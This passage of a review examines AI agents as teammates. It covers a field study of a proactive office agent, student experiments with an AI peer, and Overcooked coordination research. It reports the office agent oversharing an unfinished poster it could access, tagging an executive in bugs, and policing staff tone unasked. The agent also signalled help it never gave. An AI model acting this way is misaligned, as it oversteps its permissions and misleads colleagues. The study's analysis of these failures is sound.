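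Language models complicate the choice between a social base and an added module, because they learn social knowledge in the same training as everything else. Experiments and field studies are needed to test whether that knowledge is good enough for a workplace.

### A proactive agent in an office

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, report what happened when a large technology company put an AI agent into more than 20 of its teams. The agent, called "Team Agent", had its own account and could read a team's chats, documents and bug reports. It answered requests but also acted without being asked, for instance by filing bugs, scheduling meetings or commenting on how people spoke to one another. Its designers gave it a friendly personality. Over five months it produced more than 11,000 responses.

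In June and July 2026, researchers who had not helped to build the agent interviewed 17 of its users from 11 teams. They deliberately chose people with good and bad opinions of it. One user called the agent a "lifesaver". The agent found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and the document owner's technical lead then approved the document. The agent also persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread.

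It broke many rules that nobody had written down:

| What Team Agent did | What colleagues take for granted | What it would have had to track |
|---|---|---|
| Posted a link to an unfinished poster from a shared folder | Being able to open a file is not permission to show it to others | Whether the owner was ready to share it |
| Tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs | Senior managers do not handle bugs first | Who does which job |
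| Cited old notes as settled fact and marked differences between drafts as errors | Many files record what someone thought at the time | Which documents are still current |
| Offered to set up a meeting for people who were debating in a chat | Disagreement can be a useful part of the work | Whether a discussion has turned into a conflict |
| Reacted to messages in which people asked for help | A reaction can mean that someone is dealing with the problem | What others will conclude from its signal |

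Team Agent's reactions to requests for help are a failure of both commitment and common ground. One employee said that colleagues stopped replying because they assumed someone was handling the problem, when "really it's the agent and they're not helping me at all". People read the agent's reaction as a commitment to help, but nobody had made one. Another employee told the agent to respond less often, and it replied "Sure", but he could not find out whether or where it had stored the instruction.

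Staff responded to the agent very differently. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, while people elsewhere called it a "talkative intern" or a "failing apprentice". When an engineering lead publicly told it to stop talking, it sent him a private message asking him to raise such things offline. The lead was impressed and shared the message with his team. But an employee on another team was "freaked" out when the agent privately objected to the tone of a colleague's sarcastic joke. Another said she felt she had to be positive all the time to avoid complaints from it. Some people moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent.

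Several users wanted the agent to earn its freedom to act, as a new employee does. One team gave it only low-stakes tasks in internal chats, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. Qadri and colleagues recommend designing agents so that a team starts with tight limits on what the agent can do and loosens them as it proves reliable.

The study shows what can go wrong but not how often. It relies on what 17 people at one technology company remembered and felt, and eight of them had used the agent for a month or less. Some participants suspected that people wrote less in chats that included the agent, but Qadri and colleagues did not measure this.

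### An AI teammate in small groups

An experiment at the University of California, Irvine, measured how people communicate when an AI joins their group. Nia Nixon and colleagues published it in July 2026 as *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, and SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes it in detail. Students had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers after a climber stranded in a storm. Halfway through, they learned that he had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI called "Clever Lamarr", which ran on a small Google model and was instructed to behave like a peer.

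The AI talked more than either student in all 16 groups, but its messages contained less new information than theirs. Students in groups with an AI took up less of what others had said than students in all-human groups (scoring 0.065 against 0.098), and others took up the students' contributions about a third less. They also felt that influence was less equally shared and reported less sense of belonging (4.58 against 5.27), though the difference in belonging was only borderline statistically significant. These patterns seem to have been present from the start of the conversation.

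The design makes it hard to say how much of the effect the AI caused. A student in an AI group had one human partner instead of two, which could by itself change how people respond to each other. Comparing groups of three students with and without an added AI would have been cleaner. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, adds that the experiment tested a single fixed personality and had no strong measure of decision quality. Students felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation (a correlation of −0.52), but the researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, so they could not show that its share of the conversation was the cause.

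A later study by the same laboratory, *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), limited the agent's share of the conversation. It had 17 student teams work with an AI in weekly sessions and analysed four of them. The agent took roughly 30% of the turns, still slightly more than an equal share in a team of three students and an AI. In nine teams it questioned ideas when the group agreed too quickly. In the other eight it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged contributions that others had missed, but was not allowed to propose solutions.

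Students rated the encouraging agent less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet their teams' ratings of how well they worked together started lower than the other teams' and ended higher. The agent may have gradually drawn people in, or the students may have bonded over a teammate they found useless. The data fit the second explanation well, because the teams that found their agent least helpful improved most. The study had no all-human teams for comparison, so it cannot show whether limiting the agent's turns removed the negative effect that the July experiment had found.

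Nixon and colleagues also found that students rated an agent more helpful in sessions where it said more. In the July experiment, students felt less valued where the AI said more. The agents and questions differed, but together the results suggest that designers who adjust an agent to raise its helpfulness ratings may produce one that leaves people feeling less valued.

### Missing representation, poor defaults or an unwelcome role

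Designers can correct some of these failures without making the agent model anyone. Clever Lamarr talked too much for a three-person chat, which a limit on its turns would have prevented. Team Agent's designers could have stopped it from tagging executives or reacting to requests for help. Researchers can also collect evidence for better defaults. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), 89 people reviewed their own group chats and made 1,091 judgements about when, if ever, a helpful message should have appeared. After seeing their peers' choices, they kept their preferred moment 85% of the time. A single default therefore will not satisfy everyone where preferences differ, but it can still avoid the worst interruptions.

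The unfinished poster is better evidence of a missing representation. A fixed rule against sharing files would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have blocked the design document that someone was glad to get back. The developers ran into the same problem when they kept private conversations with Team Agent out of its group chats. This protected confidences, but it also stopped the agent from using what it had learned without revealing it, as a good project manager would. To do better, an agent has to keep track of who knows what and who is meant to know it. People find this difficult too, and one employee said that engineers could not always tell which information to share widely.

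The agent had a clue that the team was not supposed to see the poster yet, since its owner had just told them that she couldn't wait to show it to them. A colleague would have understood what she meant. The agent therefore failed at inference as well as storage, and a more capable language model might avoid the failure without any new component. Neither the office study nor the Irvine experiments compared agents with and without a model of norms or common ground, so they cannot establish whether an explicit model is necessary.

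The complaints about surveillance and unwanted feedback have a different cause. Some employees thought that only a human manager should comment on their behaviour, and one resented an agent that the company had "thrust upon us". A better model of tone would have helped the person who made the sarcastic joke, but it would not have reassured someone who objected to a machine monitoring tone in the first place. Others liked the idea, including a manager who said it would be good if the agent called him out when nobody else dared to. Teams have to decide whether they want an agent in that role, and they need a real chance to refuse. Team Agent could send private messages only to people on an approved list, yet one employee who received them did not remember anyone on her team agreeing to it.

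## Cooperation without an explicit model of the partner

Research on cooperative games comes closer than the office and student studies to comparing agents with and without a partner model. Many agents trained for these games store no estimate of a partner's trust, reliability or intentions. Some of these agents still work well with people they have never met, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that an agent must model trust.

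### Overcooked and the problem of strangers

Most of this research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. In the usual task, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. Cooks who try to step onto the same square block each other. In Counter Circuit, one of the five standard kitchens, a cook can carry each onion the long way round a central counter or leave it on the counter for the partner, which is faster if the partner picks it up. In another, Forced Coordination, neither cook can make soup alone.

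Agents usually learn the game by trying actions and repeating those that earn points. In self-play, the simplest form of this training, an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies settle on arbitrary habits, such as always walking clockwise, and then do badly with a partner who walks the other way. They lack zero-shot coordination, the ability to cooperate with a partner they have never met.

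Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced Overcooked as a test of how well agents work with people. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves but drastically worse with a program that imitated human players. Agents did better when they trained with a separate imitation built from recordings of people's games. They used this imitation only in training, and during a game they did not consult any model of the person they were playing with.

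Imitations also missed some of what people did when *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared them with recorded human play in three of the kitchens.

### Training against varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did without recordings of people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has four steps:

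1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Each starts from different random settings, so they settle on different habits. When two cooks meet head-on, for example, one agent may always pass on the left and another on the right.
2. Save three copies of each agent: one before training, one when it has reached half its final score, and one at the end. This gives 96 practice partners, from useless to expert.
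3. Freeze the partners so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool, and reward it for the soups that each pair delivers.

Because the frozen partners never adjust, the new agent can raise its score only by adjusting to them. It has to give way to a partner that always passes on the left, and do more of the cooking when its partner stands idle. The designers need not predict what any particular person will do, as long as people's habits fall within the range the pool covers.

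Practising with less skilled partners was essential to the new agent's performance. With a program that imitated human players, its team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had practised only with fully trained partners. With a partner that had learned nothing, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

Strouse and colleagues then tested the agent with 114 people online. It scored higher with them than agents trained by self-play, in a group of agents that learned together, or with an imitation of a person, and people preferred it to all three. The imitation came from a small number of recorded games, so the experiment shows that training with varied artificial partners can work better than training with a crude imitation of a person, but it might not work better than training with a good one.

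Later work found that variety in habits matters as well as variety in skill. In the user study in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained on a diverse set of conventions beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner.

### Whether these agents model their partners after all

An agent that starts without a partner model may learn one. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a general-purpose memory and rewarded them only for soups. The agents' partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served, and each agent could decide which of these jobs its partner did.

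The researchers then checked whether a simple statistical tool could estimate a partner's two speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of a game it did no better than a tool trained on random data, but it became more accurate as the agent saw more of its partner. The agents also tended to give partners the job they were faster at, including partners they had not met in training. Agents scored lower if they had no memory or had trained with only one partner.

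Other agents met the same variety of partners but could not choose their jobs. Their memories contained much less information about the partners' speeds. This result fits the outcome grids of interdependence theory, in which an agent needs to predict its partner only if the prediction could change what the agent does.

Agents trained with varied partners can therefore form an implicit model of a partner, which researchers can partly read though no engineer designed it. Their success counts against the strongest claim, that agents must have an explicit model, but not against the weaker claim that they must respond to evidence about their partner. The experiment also covered only the partners' ability, since the simulated partners had no trust in the agent that could rise or fall.

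### Recent results with people

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (May 2026), Kang, Lee and colleagues vary how the practice partners play. They pick a situation from earlier games, such as a cook standing in a particular passage, and deduct points from the partners for coming close to it. The partners then have to make soup another way, perhaps by walking round the kitchen in the other direction. The main agent plays for the ordinary score and is not told which situation its partners are avoiding. It practises partly with them and partly with copies of itself. Over time, the method penalises fewer of the situations that are needed to make soup, such as picking up a plate.

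Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven kinds of agent in each of the five kitchens, without knowing which kind they were playing with. The state-blocking agent scored highest in every kitchen. It also collided with people least often per soup delivered and received the highest ratings for coordination. Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each kitchen, which may have given it some advantage.

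Their agent does include a small partner model, a network that predicts the partner's next move from the current state. Without it, the agent's average score in Counter Circuit with separately trained partners fell from 168 to 142, still above the 107 of Fictitious Co-Play. Without the obstructed practice partners, the score fell to 38. With artificial partners, then, practice with obstructed partners mattered far more than the predictor, but the 40 participants did not play with a version that lacked the predictor.

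An agent can also adapt to a partner by consulting recent games. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, first trained pairs of agents in which one had a hidden preference, such as an aversion to picking up dishes, and the other learned to work with it. They then trained a third agent, CooT, to predict, from five games with such a partner, what the well-adapted teammate would do next. When CooT meets a new partner, its network stays fixed and only its record of the last five games changes. After a sudden switch of partner, it reached its usual score with the new one within six games.

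Thirty-six people played eight games in a row with each of four agents in one kitchen:

| Agent | Average score | Rated adaptivity | Chosen as best partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Trained with a population selected for varied behaviour | 53.0 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitates well-adapted teammates, without a record of past games | 51.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Trained with partners that had hidden preferences | 40.5 | 2.2 | 5 |

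CooT's lead is encouraging, but its margin over the runner-up is only slightly larger than the uncertainty Wang and colleagues report for CooT's own score. The agent in the last row did worse than plain imitation, so practice with varied partners does not guarantee good results with people.

Wang and colleagues also tested a separate summary of the partner. They added a network that compressed recent games into a short numerical code to the agent in the last row, and its average score over five kitchens with artificial partners fell from 56.2 to 40.2. CooT, which used the games themselves, scored 68.8. This is evidence that a separate summary can make an agent worse, but this one was a learned code that the researchers suspect was noisy. A readable estimate of how often a partner succeeds might have done better. CooT's performance also declined when its record grew beyond five games, probably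 because the older games no longer matched the partner's behaviour.

Designers can also make an agent easier to work with by building in a structure that people already use. In Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025), *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, one network chooses the next job from a fixed list, such as putting an onion in the pot, and another carries it out. When paired with people, these agents scored at least 18% more than agents with the same practice partners but without this structure.

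Forty-seven people compared one pair of agents and 24 compared another. Both groups found the structured agents more understandable and cooperative, and the group of 24 also trusted the structured agent more. The agents achieved this without estimating people's trust. But the study does not show that the extra trust was well calibrated, and the researchers suggest adding explicit models of teammates in future.

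### How well Overcooked tests coordination

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in much of this evidence. When they played with existing agents and left plates on several counters, some agents stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. These agents had learned every step needed to make soup, but had never practised in a kitchen with plates in those places. They would have failed in the same way if the plates had got there by accident, so the failure is weak evidence of whether they understood their partner.

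To see how often this was the problem, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play. They trained ten more by self-play that started from situations collected when different agents had played together. No agent ever trained with a different agent, so they could not agree on shared habits. The table shows average scores with unfamiliar partners in the three kitchens where self-play had caused large losses:

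| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Self-play from varied situations |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 |

Most of the earlier failures therefore came from unfamiliar situations, but some difficulty with unfamiliar partners remained. In Coordination Ring, the better-prepared agents scored 71 points lower with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves.

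This finding weakens the case for agents trained against varied partners. Training with 96 partners, or with a set of obstructed ones, also puts an agent in many more situations, so its success with people may show mainly that it is hard to confuse, and only secondarily that it adapts to the person. Changes to the kitchen can also confuse such agents. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues swapped two squares in each kitchen, agents trained by their version of Fictitious Co-Play averaged fewer than nine points with copies of themselves, while their structured agents averaged 127. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), You, Ha and colleagues addressed the same weakness by training with 6,000 computer-generated kitchens as well as varied partners. Their agent did better than rival methods when it played with people in kitchens it had not seen before.

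Kang and colleagues' second game provides some evidence that does not depend on Overcooked. Four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal, and they can divide the goals among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play agents averaged 990 points with their own copies and 77 with separately trained ones, while state-blocking agents averaged 957 with separately trained ones. The partners' habits do conflict in this game, but each agent can see where the others are, so it can do well by heading for whichever goal they leave free.

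Gessler and colleagues therefore built harder tasks in which each cook sees only the nearby squares and only one can see which recipe the customer wants:

- In one task, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other, but this costs points.
- Another has no button. The cooks have to invent a signal, and can work out what it means only from whether a delivery earns points.
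- In a third, the only clue to the recipe is what the informed cook puts in the pot.

Self-play agents invented codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, that unfamiliar partners did not understand. In the simpler version of the button task, the agents averaged 154 points with copies of themselves and −55 with unfamiliar partners, because they kept delivering the wrong soup. Fictitious Co-Play averaged between 1 and 46 points with unfamiliar partners across the six new kitchens, although Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small pool of practice partners. No method came close to solving all the tasks.

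The new tasks require common ground, so an agent has to work out what its partner knows and means. An explicit partner model should help with this, but Gessler and colleagues did not test an agent that had one. The failures show that varied practice is not enough for these tasks, but they do not show what would be enough.

### The same agent with and without theory of mind

A more direct test is to add a partner model to an agent and see whether its team does better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, using a kitchen task in which a person and an agent made three kinds of burger against the clock. The agent combined fixed rules with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In one version, the language model regularly wrote a short note on the person's habits, such as preferring to prepare bread first, and on how the agent should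 adjust. The other version had no such note.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 80 people and kept the data from 68. Each person played three games with each version and knew only that there were two kinds of agent. The participants were divided into four groups that differed in who could send messages. The table shows the average of each person's best score:

| Who could send messages | Without theory of mind | With theory of mind |
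|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The theory-of-mind module made no significant difference to scores in any group. Averaged over all 68 people, scores with and without it differed by about 0.2 points. But people agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when it had the module, a small but statistically significant effect (standardised difference of 0.34). People who could send messages also found the game easier with the module.

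Showing that an agent contains a component therefore does not show that the component changes the team. Before the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired each version with a scripted partner for ten games, and the one with the module scored higher, 136 to 115.5. They took this as proof that the module improved performance, but scores varied so much between games that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Even if the gain was real, it did not carry over to teams with people.

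One reason may be that people made up for what the agent lacked. Many said they watched what it did and adjusted their own work. Another is that the version without the module still received the recent history of the person's actions, which the language model regularly reviewed to improve the agent's play. The experiment therefore compared an agent that had a written description of the person with one that had only the history. A newer language model might write more useful descriptions, or need them even less.

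The module's effect on people's feelings could also be a risk. People who feel that an agent understands them may trust it more, but in this experiment the module did not make the agent better at cooking.

### Letting the person do the modelling

If people adapt to agents so readily, designers might leave the modelling to them. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. People got 55.5% right alone. After allowing for question difficulty, they estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and that working with Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 16, even though Llama got only 39% right by itself.

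Some people gained more than others from working with an AI, and the people who did best alone did not always do best with it. Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate how far people tailored their messages to what the AI was likely to know and be able to do. People who tailored their messages more performed better with the AI but not reliably better alone. The AI also gave the same person better answers on questions where that person tailored their messages more.

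These results support the view that a person can supply the partner model. Riedl and Weidmann take them as a sign that the person adapts to the AI while the AI does not adapt to the person. But they did not assign people to think about the AI more or less, so the evidence is correlational. They also inferred perspective-taking from people's messages, and a clear message may get a better answer even if its writer wasn't thinking about what the AI knows.

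One drawback of relying on the person is that the benefit goes mainly to people who are good at working out what an AI knows. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that someone who showed no sign of this skill would gain nothing measurable from the AI, and they suggest training models to respond to what users know and think. Modelling a partner also takes attention, and a medic who is stopping someone's bleeding has little to spare. Even in the burger experiment, most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, and they said that writing to the agent got in the way of cooking.

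Designers can make the person's task easier. People found the structured agents of Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues easier to understand, probably because those agents worked in steps that people recognise. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes an Overcooked screen with arrows showing where the agent will probably go next. Such features provide the observability and predictability that Johnson and colleagues recommend, without requiring the agent to know anything about the person.

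### How much trust a kitchen requires

Defenders of trust models can reply that these games require little trust. Most games last only a minute or two. Both cooks earn the same points, so neither has a reason to cheat, and benevolence and integrity have no role. A person who trusts the agent too much loses, at worst, a soup and a few points, whereas a medic who makes the same mistake under a beam may be killed.

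The reply is mostly right, but Overcooked does involve some trust in ability. A cook who leaves an onion on the counter saves time if the partner moves it and loses time if the partner ignores it, so the situation meets Razin and Feigh's condition for trust. Agents trained with partners of varied skill face this risk and can handle it without separately estimating a partner's reliability.

It is less clear that the same training would work where people's trust in the agent matters. Kang and colleagues' agent practised for 30 million steps, which is possible only in simulation. Engineers can simulate medics who are fast or slow, but to teach a robot when to reassure a medic and when to warn her, they would also need simulated medics whose trust rises and falls. They might use a formula such as Guo and Yang's, in which case the robot would have no explicit model of trust but its training would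 depend on one. Or a wide range of crude trust habits might be enough, just as a pool of crude cooks was enough for Strouse and colleagues. Finding out whether either approach works would require a trial with people who have something to lose.

The objection about low stakes also applies to much of the evidence for trust models, including the experiments in which trust-aware robots cleared a table or picked up groceries. Neither those experiments nor the Overcooked studies compared a trust-aware agent with one trained with varied partners. A fair test would have cautious and careless people do a risky task with each of two robots, one that models trust and one trained with many simulated cautious and careless partners.
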